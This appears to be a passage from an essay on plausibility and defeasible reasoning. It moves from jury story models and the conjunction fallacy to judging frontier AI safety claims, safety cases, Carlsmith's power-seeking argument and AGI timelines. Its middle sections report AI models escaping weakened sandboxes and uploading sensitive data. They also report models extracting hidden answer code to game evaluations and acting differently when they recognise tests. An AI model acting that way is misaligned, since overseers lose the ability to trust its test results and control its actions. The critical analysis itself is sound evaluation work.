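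Pennington and Hastie (1988), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, then tested whether stories affect verdicts. They had 130 students listen to a recorded summary of the evidence in a murder case and decide whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence was the same for everyone, but the order varied. In story order, the statements followed the sequence of events. In witness order, they came in the order in which the witnesses had given them at the original trial. The researchers varied the order separately for each side, and the table gives the percentage of students who voted guilty:

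| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78 per cent voted guilty, compared with 31 per cent when only the defence's was. The order of the statements is not evidence about who did what, so a gap of 47 percentage points is disturbing. When both sides used the same order, 59 or 63 per cent voted guilty, depending on the order, a difference that could easily be chance with only about thirty students in each group. A side seems to benefit from an easy story mainly when its opponent's story is hard to follow.

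The students heard a short summary and did not discuss the case with anyone. The effect may be smaller in a real trial, where lawyers can present a story in their opening and closing speeches whatever the order of the witnesses. Jill Huntley and Mark Costanzo (2003) found a similar link between stories and verdicts in simulated civil cases about sexual harassment. *Thin empirics*, another commentary on Allen and Pardo, praises the story model but calls it too narrow a basis for a general theory of how courts find facts. Some cases involve little storytelling. If the only question is whether a signature is genuine, a juror may just compare two handwriting experts.

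### When detail makes a claim seem likelier

Adding details to a story makes it easier to imagine but can't make it more probable, because a conjunction is never more probable than any of its members. People often judge the more detailed story more probable, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

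They found a similar effect in experts. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the probability of an event in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the other considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. On average, the forecasters judged the more detailed scenario more than three times as likely, though it could not happen without the simpler one.

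No forecaster saw both scenarios, so none contradicted himself. The invasion probably reminded the second group of a way relations might break down. If so, the first group's mistake was considering too few possible causes of the suspension.

Critics have mainly questioned the example of Linda. Some people may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57 per cent still preferred the conjunction. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many people don't understand "probable" in the mathematical sense and may take it to mean something like "credible". But this misunderstanding can't explain all the results. When Ashley Sides and colleagues (2002) asked people which of two claims they would rather bet on, many chose the conjunction, even though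 the simpler claim was bound to win whenever the conjunction did.

Asking about numbers of people helps more. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They found that 65 per cent of respondents wrongly gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made this mistake. Thinking about individual people probably makes it easier to see that one group is part of another. Hertwig and Kahneman later tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found that asking for numbers of people did not always remove the error.

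Rescher's weakest-link rule doesn't justify the students' answer either, since under it a conjunction never gets a higher grade than any of its parts. The answer makes more sense if "plausible" refers to how well a claim fits or explains the facts. Linda's history leads us to expect a feminist but gives us no reason to expect a bank teller, so the longer claim fits the description better. A good fit can therefore make a claim feel likely when it isn't.

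A detailed story can be more probable than a vague one. The rule about conjunctions applies only when we compare a story with the same story plus a further detail. A detailed account of a burglary may well be more probable than the short claim that the masked man owns the shop. Adding a detail also barely lowers a story's probability when we have good evidence for the detail, such as a camera recording of the man breaking the window.

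Coherence can also make a story more probable. If its claims tend to be true or false together, like the entries in a harbour log that may be forged, the whole story is more probable than the same number of individually equally probable but unrelated claims. But jurors who fill gaps in the testimony with guesses about motives may feel surer of the resulting story because it is coherent, even though each guess adds another way for it to be wrong.

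### How people judge plausibility

*Plausibility Judgments in Conceptual Change and Epistemic Cognition* (Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra, 2015) examines how people learning about science make these judgements. Drawing on Rescher, it defines plausibility as a judgement that an explanation is potentially true, which falls short of believing it. People often make such judgements without deliberate thought, and emotions and motives can affect them. In one study, readers' plausibility judgements about climate change were related to how trustworthy they thought the author was and how certain the claims sounded. An author can sound certain without good evidence, so apparent certainty is a poor guide unless authors express themselves carefully.

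In several of these studies, people rated statements or explanations from 1 (greatly implausible or even impossible) to 10 (highly plausible), and often rated two rival explanations highly. Lombardi and colleagues take this as a sign that people were not reasoning about probability, though they admit that participants may have understood "plausible" in other ways. The ratings are weak evidence for this. Human activity and changes in the sun could both contribute to a warmer climate, so someone could consistently think both explanations probable unless the question clearly required a choice between them.

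An earlier classroom study by Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum (2013) tested whether explicit comparison changes these judgements. One group of middle-school students compared two explanations of current climate change, one based on human activity and the other on energy from the sun. They judged whether each piece of evidence supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each explanation. Their plausibility ratings shifted towards the human explanation and their knowledge improved, and the improvement was still there six months later. A second group, which did a climate activity without this kind of evaluation, showed no such changes.

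This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which explanation scientists accept and chose the evidence for the students to compare. Comparison may help less when someone has picked the evidence to favour one side. It probably helps mainly by making people ask how well each piece of evidence fits the explanation they don't prefer. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a witness saw a murder suspect driving into town before the crime. This fits the prosecution's story that he was on his way to kill someone, but it fits his own story that he was visiting his mother just as well. The sighting helps to show that he was in town, but it gives a juror no reason to prefer the prosecution's story.

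## Judging the claim that an AI system is safe

Good test results for an AI model can fit two explanations, much as the sighting of the murder suspect did. The model may behave well in general, or only when it recognises a test. This makes it hard to judge the claim that a given frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, will not take seriously harmful unauthorised actions in use.

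An action is unauthorised if neither the user nor the developer has permitted it. People increasingly use these models as agents, which run commands, change files and visit websites to complete a task. If someone asks an agent to free up disk space, for example, it might delete a company's only copy of its accounts. The claim doesn't cover harm that a user deliberately asks for.

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), which covers its abilities and safety, the company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A model is misaligned if it acts on aims or habits that its developer did not intend. We could accept this rating and still doubt the claim, because an agent that deleted the accounts would do serious harm without causing a catastrophe.

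### What tests can sample

According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's most comprehensive test of alignment is an automated audit that covers thousands of simulated scenarios. A popular model will receive far more tasks than that. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of every 100,000. A test of 3,000 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding no such action. Over a million tasks, we would expect ten.

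Testers can find rare failures faster by tempting a model to break the rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. A model could solve most of the more than 1,800 scenarios only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

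So Opus 5.5 sometimes takes unauthorised actions, though much less often than Mythos 5. The 3.3 per cent comes from tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the rules. Few users set such tasks, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the model will take unauthorised actions in use. Using a stray password is also not always seriously harmful.

Another approach is to take the tasks from real use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it tasks that people had previously given to an older model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25 per cent of real coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, the new model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. This method gives a better estimate of how often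 such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but it misses new kinds of task that people will try only once they have a more capable model.

A model can also exploit a flaw in the test. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model often broke the rules, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Transformer reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Although the test was meant to measure ability, the rule-breaking is also some evidence about how the model behaves.

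### Who vouches for the evidence

Rescher would ask how reliable the sources for the claim are. The table lists the main evidence about Opus 5.5 that bears on it:

| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The best score of any model so far on the automated audit | Anthropic | Whether behaviour in simulations matches behaviour in use |
| Fewer hard-to-reverse actions, and fewer outside set limits, than recent models | Anthropic | How often such actions still happen |
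| Few escapes from the weakened sandbox | Anthropic | How serious the remaining escapes would be |
| Research ability far below that of Anthropic's own scientists and engineers | Anthropic, which says outside tests agree | What the model would do with the ability it has |
| A general argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic | Whether an argument about earlier models still holds |

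The outside tests add less than they might seem to. METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks over ten business days, to find out whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR expressly did not assess whether the model was aligned, so its credibility on research ability does not support a claim of alignment. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, though METR drafted it and approved the final text.

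That leaves Anthropic as the main source. It knows more about its models than any outsider, but it also makes money by releasing them. A single rating for the company would hide the fact that some of its statements are easier to believe than others. It has little reason to invent bad news, such as the finding in the system card that Opus 5.5, without the usual safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. We have more reason to look for outside confirmation when Anthropic reports that a model has the best alignment score so far. (Grading the evidence in this way is an application of Rescher's theory, not something Anthropic or METR proposes.)

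### Four arguments for "very unlikely"

The rating of "low" for Opus 5.5 depends on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August. Anthropic builds its case there from eight main claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Roughly, this would be a serious fault that nobody has noticed and that affects a model's behaviour across most situations. Anthropic supports the claim with four arguments:

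1. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such a fault is unlikely.
2. Experience with adversarially designed training suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training these models received produced such a fault.
4. The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

Each argument alone shows at most that the fault is "unlikely", but together they are supposed to show that it is "very unlikely". So Anthropic is relying on accrual. Under Rescher's best-source rule, the conclusion would be no stronger than the best of the four arguments. Pollock would ask how often models turn out to be sound when all four kinds of evidence favour them, but nobody has a long enough record to answer.

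Accrual is reasonable here to the extent that the arguments are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a hidden fault start at 1 to 4 and that each argument halves them. If all four arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5 per cent. But experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment both rely partly on tests. If models can recognise the tests, both arguments may fail together. With only the other two arguments, the odds would be 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 per cent.

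The difference matters because Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has a pervasive hidden fault. The low overall rating therefore relies heavily on the claim that such faults are very unlikely, so that claim is a good one for a critic to examine first.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is an undercutting defeater for good test results.

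Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, before any tests, that a model would do something seriously harmful in use. If it is safe, it always passes the tests. If it is unsafe, it passes only 5 per cent of the time when it doesn't recognise them, but always passes when it does. We then learn that the model has passed:

| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the tests | Chance that the model is unsafe, given that it passed |
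|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the worst case, passing is no evidence that the model is safe, just as looking red under the red lamp was no evidence that an object was red. Even then, passing doesn't make the model more likely to be unsafe than it was before.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles that forbid such actions. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that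 it explained part of the improvement.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a result from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (February 2026). Suppressing this awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is bad news, since it suggests that awareness was improving the test results. The modest size of the increase is somewhat reassuring, because we would expect a larger change if good behaviour had depended entirely on recognising the tests, provided that the suppression worked.

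Models' suspicion that they are being tested has remained a problem since Opus 5.5. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict. In tests with a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Better training could explain the drop, but so could a greater tendency to recognise tests. Comparing escape rates in runs with and without expressed suspicion would help separate these explanations, though not decisively, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

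Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 addresses the worry that a model might hide its real behaviour. One of its main claims is that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The August report likewise claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model can't keep up a deception, we have less reason to distrust its good results.

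However, the answer gets weaker as models become more capable, and it works less well against simpler kinds of evaluation awareness than against deliberate deception. A model may behave differently in tests without planning to, because it has learned that certain unrealistic details go with a certain kind of answer, just as a driver may slow down on seeing a police car without thinking.

Evidence from real use avoids much of this difficulty, because a model that usually isn't being tested has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of an earlier model, Opus 5. The company's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses involved attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. But a rate just below 0.01 per cent would still mean nearly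 a thousand attempts in ten million responses, and monitoring reveals only the attempts it can detect.

### What the incidents of 2026 rebut

When Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated "very low", and showed no new worrying tendencies. Six days later, Anthropic reported incidents in which its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. By 1 September, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", saying the incidents had made it less certain.

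This is an example of defeasible reasoning. The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5 may have been correct, but the rating for Opus 5 depended on the earlier rating, so new doubts about the earlier models affected it too.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes some less serious cases. Claude models exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a restriction on access to data, among other things. Some of the websites in these cases belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

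What the incidents rebut depends on exactly what someone claims:

- **"Claude models never take unauthorised actions."** The incidents refute this.
- **"Tests can't affect real systems."** They refute this too, at least for the tests involved.
- **"Claude models don't secretly pursue aims of their own."** They leave this standing. In its monitoring of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the unauthorised attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task.
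- **"Opus 5.5 will not take seriously harmful unauthorised actions in use."** They count against this without refuting it.

The summer incidents don't refute the claim about Opus 5.5, partly because they happened in cybersecurity tests, where the tasks themselves may call for hacking. An agent asked to tidy a spreadsheet has much less reason to attack anything. The incidents also happened before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the company has since added test scenarios modelled on real incidents.

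But Anthropic can't treat earlier models as irrelevant, because experience with them is also one of its four arguments against hidden faults. If it counts their good behaviour as evidence that a new model is safe, it has to consider their bad behaviour too. The finding that the models were only trying to finish the user's task weakens the case for a hidden aim, but an agent that deletes a company's accounts while trying to help still harms the company.

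Evaluation awareness could also make a model behave worse in real use. A model that mistakes a real system for part of a test may be less careful with that system. So besides showing that a model behaves well when it suspects a test, we need to know what it does when that suspicion is wrong.

### Safety cases

Someone has to connect test results, monitoring records and incidents before they can support a conclusion. One way to do that is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but that the debate about using them for frontier AI is still new.

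*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden of proof on developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" here means that a system poses no unacceptable risk. This is a more realistic standard than proof that it will never do serious harm, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. It makes sense to put the burden on developers, since they have most of the evidence and choose whether to release the model. If critics instead had to prove a model dangerous, a developer could help its own case by testing less.

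A safety case has three main parts. A claim says what is supposed to be true of the system, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is good enough. A much simplified case for Opus 5.5, which is not Anthropic's own, might run:

1. In tests, Opus 5.5 takes seriously harmful unauthorised actions very rarely, if at all.
2. It behaves no worse in use than it does in tests.
3. So it takes such actions very rarely, if at all, in use.

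The two premises are linked, and they need different evidence. A thousand more tests of the same kind would strengthen the first premise but add almost no support for the second. This is easy to see when the argument is written out, but a reader of a 200-page system card may notice only that there are many tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has helped develop safety cases for frontier models. In 2024, its researchers and others published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The developer first describes how attackers might use the model to do harm, then chooses tasks that represent the difficult steps in these attacks and tests the model on them. If the model fails, the developer argues that it could not help attackers much.

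That approach suits claims about what a model can't do. If a model fails at every important step of an attack, even with expert help, we don't have to know whether it would try to carry one out, though we do have to rule out that it failed on purpose. Opus 5.5 has escaped from the sandbox, so we know it is capable of unauthorised actions. Anyone making a safety case for it must therefore argue that it won't take seriously harmful ones, or that safeguards will stop them. Both are harder to establish by testing than a lack of capability.

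### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

The obvious objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what we already believe. A team whose job is to argue that a model is safe will look for reasons to think so, and may stop looking once the document seems convincing. A tidy structure can also make weak evidence look better than it is. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters* notes that safety cases often contain incomplete, inconsistent or unsound arguments.

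The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby reply in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their method for building these arguments. The method requires people to search actively for defeaters by developing counterclaims and even whole opposing cases. The finished case must record the defeaters it has answered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method includes both undercutting and rebutting defeaters, the two kinds that Pollock distinguished. So the connection with Pollock is part of the method itself, unlike the use of Rescher's ratings to grade Anthropic and METR.

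For the premise that Opus 5.5 behaves no worse in use than in tests, part of the record might look like this:

1. **Defeater:** the model may recognise the tests.
2. **Answer:** in an earlier model, suppressing this awareness made misbehaviour only modestly more common.
3. **Defeater for the answer:** the suppression may have been incomplete, and Opus 5.5 may differ from the earlier model.
4. **Further work:** repeat the experiment on Opus 5.5 and compare the results with monitoring of real use.

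This record shows readers where the argument stops and doubt remains, which they could easily miss in a document that gave only the answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want the arguments to be mainly deductive, with other kinds of step only where absolutely necessary. As with the policeman's argument, this only moves the doubt into the premises, but critics then know where to direct their questions. They don't think confidence in a case can be reduced to a single measurement, so they would presumably not want to summarise it with a plausibility index.

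They go too far, at least for frontier models, when they say that a completed case establishes "not merely its plausibility but its soundness and indefeasibility". A sound argument needs true premises, and nobody can yet be certain that a model will behave in use as it does in tests. Answering every defeater we have found doesn't show that there are no others. The summer incidents, for example, were a defeater for the July rating of Opus 5, and they became public only after Anthropic had issued it. A more modest conclusion would be that the claim has survived a search for objections, which is worth a good deal if the search was serious.

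*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes a suggestion by Rushby and colleagues that a systematic search may counteract confirmation bias, and "may" seems the right word. To make the search more systematic, the paper surveys defeaters reported in published cases, sorts them into types and tries the result on a new case. Such a list helps a team think of objections it would otherwise overlook. It helps less with a new problem such as evaluation awareness, which doesn't arise for bridges or brakes, and it can't make a team want to find an objection that would delay its own product.

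Outside reviewers with enough access can help with that. Anthropic (2025) tried this by giving a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 to METR and to an internal team responsible for challenging the company's alignment work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw an unredacted version of the company's argument about Opus 4.6. They thought it generally presented the evidence clearly, but that more analysis would improve it in places. This kind of review bears much more directly on the claim than METR's later tests of research ability, because the reviewers examined the argument about misaligned behaviour itself. A similar review would be useful for every model whose rating depends on such an argument. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, but it is hardly independent because Claude was assessing an argument about its own model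 family.

Another safeguard is to say in advance what evidence would change the rating. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, and Anthropic again rated the risk as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees. But he complains that such assessments are ultimately a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the new model has crossed a line. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, though he disputes Anthropic's decision about the model's effect on AI research.

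The complaint is serious for anyone trying to rebut a rating. If Anthropic had said beforehand that an escape rate above 10 per cent, or a single serious incident in ordinary use, would raise the rating from "low", outsiders could check whether the evidence had defeated the claim. Without such a commitment, people can disagree about whether 3.1 per cent is reassuring, and the developer can always decide afterwards that it is.

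## Judging arguments about AI catastrophe, timelines and consciousness

We can check a claim about one AI model against tests and incidents. We have much less evidence about whether AI will end human control of the future, when it will match people at their jobs, or whether it could be conscious. As far as anyone can tell, none of this has happened yet, so our conclusions depend heavily on how we combine indirect evidence.

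### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes one of the most detailed arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power. He calls them APS systems (for "advanced, planning, strategically aware"). He worries that a system whose goals differ from ours might try to take power from us, because power is useful for almost any goal.

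The table sets out his argument about what will happen by 2070. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Given the earlier premises | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
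| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. | 95% | 5.1% |

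Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate was now above 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Small changes in the premises' probabilities can move the total that far. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings it to 12 per cent, and lowering them by ten brings it to 2 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave totals ranging from about 1 to about 40 per cent.

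Applying the weakest-link rule to the middle column would wrongly give the catastrophe a plausibility of at least 0.4, because the column's smallest number is 40 per cent, nearly eight times the product. Rescher grades each claim by itself, but Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the fifth premise, "nearly all humans will lose power to AI", is the probability that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow that far, given that one had already happened. His probability for the fifth premise by itself is only a little over 5 per cent, because it can hardly be true unless the fourth is.

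Readers need the same care when someone rewords the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates the premises as unconditional claims and says he has done so. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities don't fit the reworded premises.

Carlsmith's probabilities also measure something different from Rescher's grades. He gives the sixth premise 95 per cent, the highest of all, but says he hasn't thought about it very much. He drew on several investigations by colleagues for the first premise, which he gives 65 per cent. The first premise might well deserve the higher grade by Rescher's standard, because it has better support.

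### Does splitting a claim into stages lower the number?

Critics of arguments like this one speak of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists stages that must all happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. By Silver's reasoning, once Trump had passed the first four, he would still have only a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two, or 25 per cent overall. *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance when he had in fact passed four.

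In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) quotes the main diagnosis, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The probability for each stage should be the one we would give it after learning that every earlier stage had happened. If Trump had won four stages, he would be a stronger candidate than the one Silver probably had in mind when he chose his numbers.

Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried to avoid it by making each probability conditional. He says that the fourth went up a lot once he assumed the second and third. It is hard to tell whether it went up enough, since he had to imagine what he would believe in a world quite unlike ours.

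He also mentions that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every added premise lowers the total. To test this, he recast the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. If splitting the argument into more premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But this is a weak test, because he had already settled on 5 per cent and was trying to keep his answers consistent. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

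Rohin Shah came closer to an independent check. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, which he later thought should be about 4. So Carlsmith isn't the only one to reach a low total. But Shah used the same six stages, so any distortion they cause would have affected his estimate too.

Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore accepts that his product is a lower bound, though he would add only a percentage point or two. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thinks 5 per cent is much too low, partly because he expects powerful AI sooner. That is a disagreement about the first premise, and it would remain however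 we split the argument.

Listing more routes to disaster isn't enough to fix the problem. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that doing so can make the estimate too high in the same way. Ten independent routes, each with a modest-sounding 5 per cent chance, give a 40 per cent chance that at least one leads to disaster. The objection to stages is a good reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5 per cent, but we can't use it to work out the right number.

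### What a vivid scenario assumes

The opposite complaint is that a good story makes many assumptions feel like one. An obvious target is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, largely agrees with the complaint in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he sees value in working through specific hypotheses even if a particular one is unlikely.

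If a scenario has twenty details, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty are right is only 12 per cent. A reader who finds the story easy to imagine may overlook this, as people do in the conjunction fallacy. But one wrong detail isn't a reason to dismiss the general danger, which doesn't depend on that detail.

Carlsmith's argument is less open to this complaint because he puts his assumptions in a numbered list. His fourth premise is also true if some deployed systems do the damage, by whatever means. But some of the premises are themselves conjunctions. The first requires systems with three properties at once, and the third requires dangerous systems to be both easier to build and attractive to deploy. Carlsmith says the whole picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and suspects that such visions of the future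 are generally wrong.

So his total could be too low for one reason and too high for another. The best we can do is ask whether the outcome requires each stage, and how likely that stage would seem if we had watched the earlier ones happen.

Neither complaint addresses whether AI systems would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the thesis behind the expectation that they would, roughly that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, his argument is an undercutting defeater for the expectation that AI will seek power. How much Carlsmith's total should fall depends on how far his third and fourth premises rely on the thesis. Halving the probability of each premise would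 lower the total to about 1.3 per cent.

### Timelines as conflicting testimony

Carlsmith's first premise is about when AI will become powerful enough, and forecasts of this seem to conflict badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records at predicting events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives much earlier dates. The two are about different things, however:

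| | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Condition | Most of the panel agree before 2100 that this has happened (80% likely) | None |
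| Median forecast | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |

Both forecasts could be right. An AI company might no longer need its programmers in 2028, even if AI remains worse than good lawyers, or too expensive to replace them, until 2050. A median also allows for earlier and later dates, and the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier, on the same condition.

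The condition makes the panel's forecast later than it looks. If there is an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree by 2100, and an even chance that they will do so by 2050 if they ever do, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly. Panelists may also take some years to agree after the system exists. Predictions of other people's judgments are easy to misreport. The institute revised its first account of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected to how it framed a question of that kind.

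The median expert on the panel also thought that by 2030 AI would have an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster said 2028. This is easier than replacing every engineer, so some disagreement with Kokotajlo probably remains, but it is much smaller than the gap between 2028 and 2050 suggests.

### What a track record does to a source

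When two sources disagree, Rescher would have us ask which is more reliable. The same survey provides some evidence about the panel's reliability. When it opened on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time took people about 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. The increase was already more than four-fifths of what the experts expected by December.

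This error should lower our rating of the panel on short-term AI progress in software. It matters less for predicting when AI will outperform lawyers, which also depends on other things. The direction of the error matters too, and a single rating doesn't record it. We can still tell the time from a clock that is always ten minutes slow if we know about the fault. Similarly, if the panel regularly expects too little progress, we should treat its estimate of 2050 as probably too late instead of ignoring it. But one survey is weak evidence that the panel regularly makes this error.

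According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and then Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarterly update. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In its next update, the AI Futures Project said its timelines had become slightly shorter again and that it was somewhat more confident because its model and evidence had improved.

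We shouldn't trust forecasters less for responding to evidence. But if a median can move by a year and a half in three months, and two colleagues can differ by two years, we shouldn't take "mid-2028" to be accurate to within six months. Nobody has a record of predicting this milestone correctly, since it hasn't happened yet.

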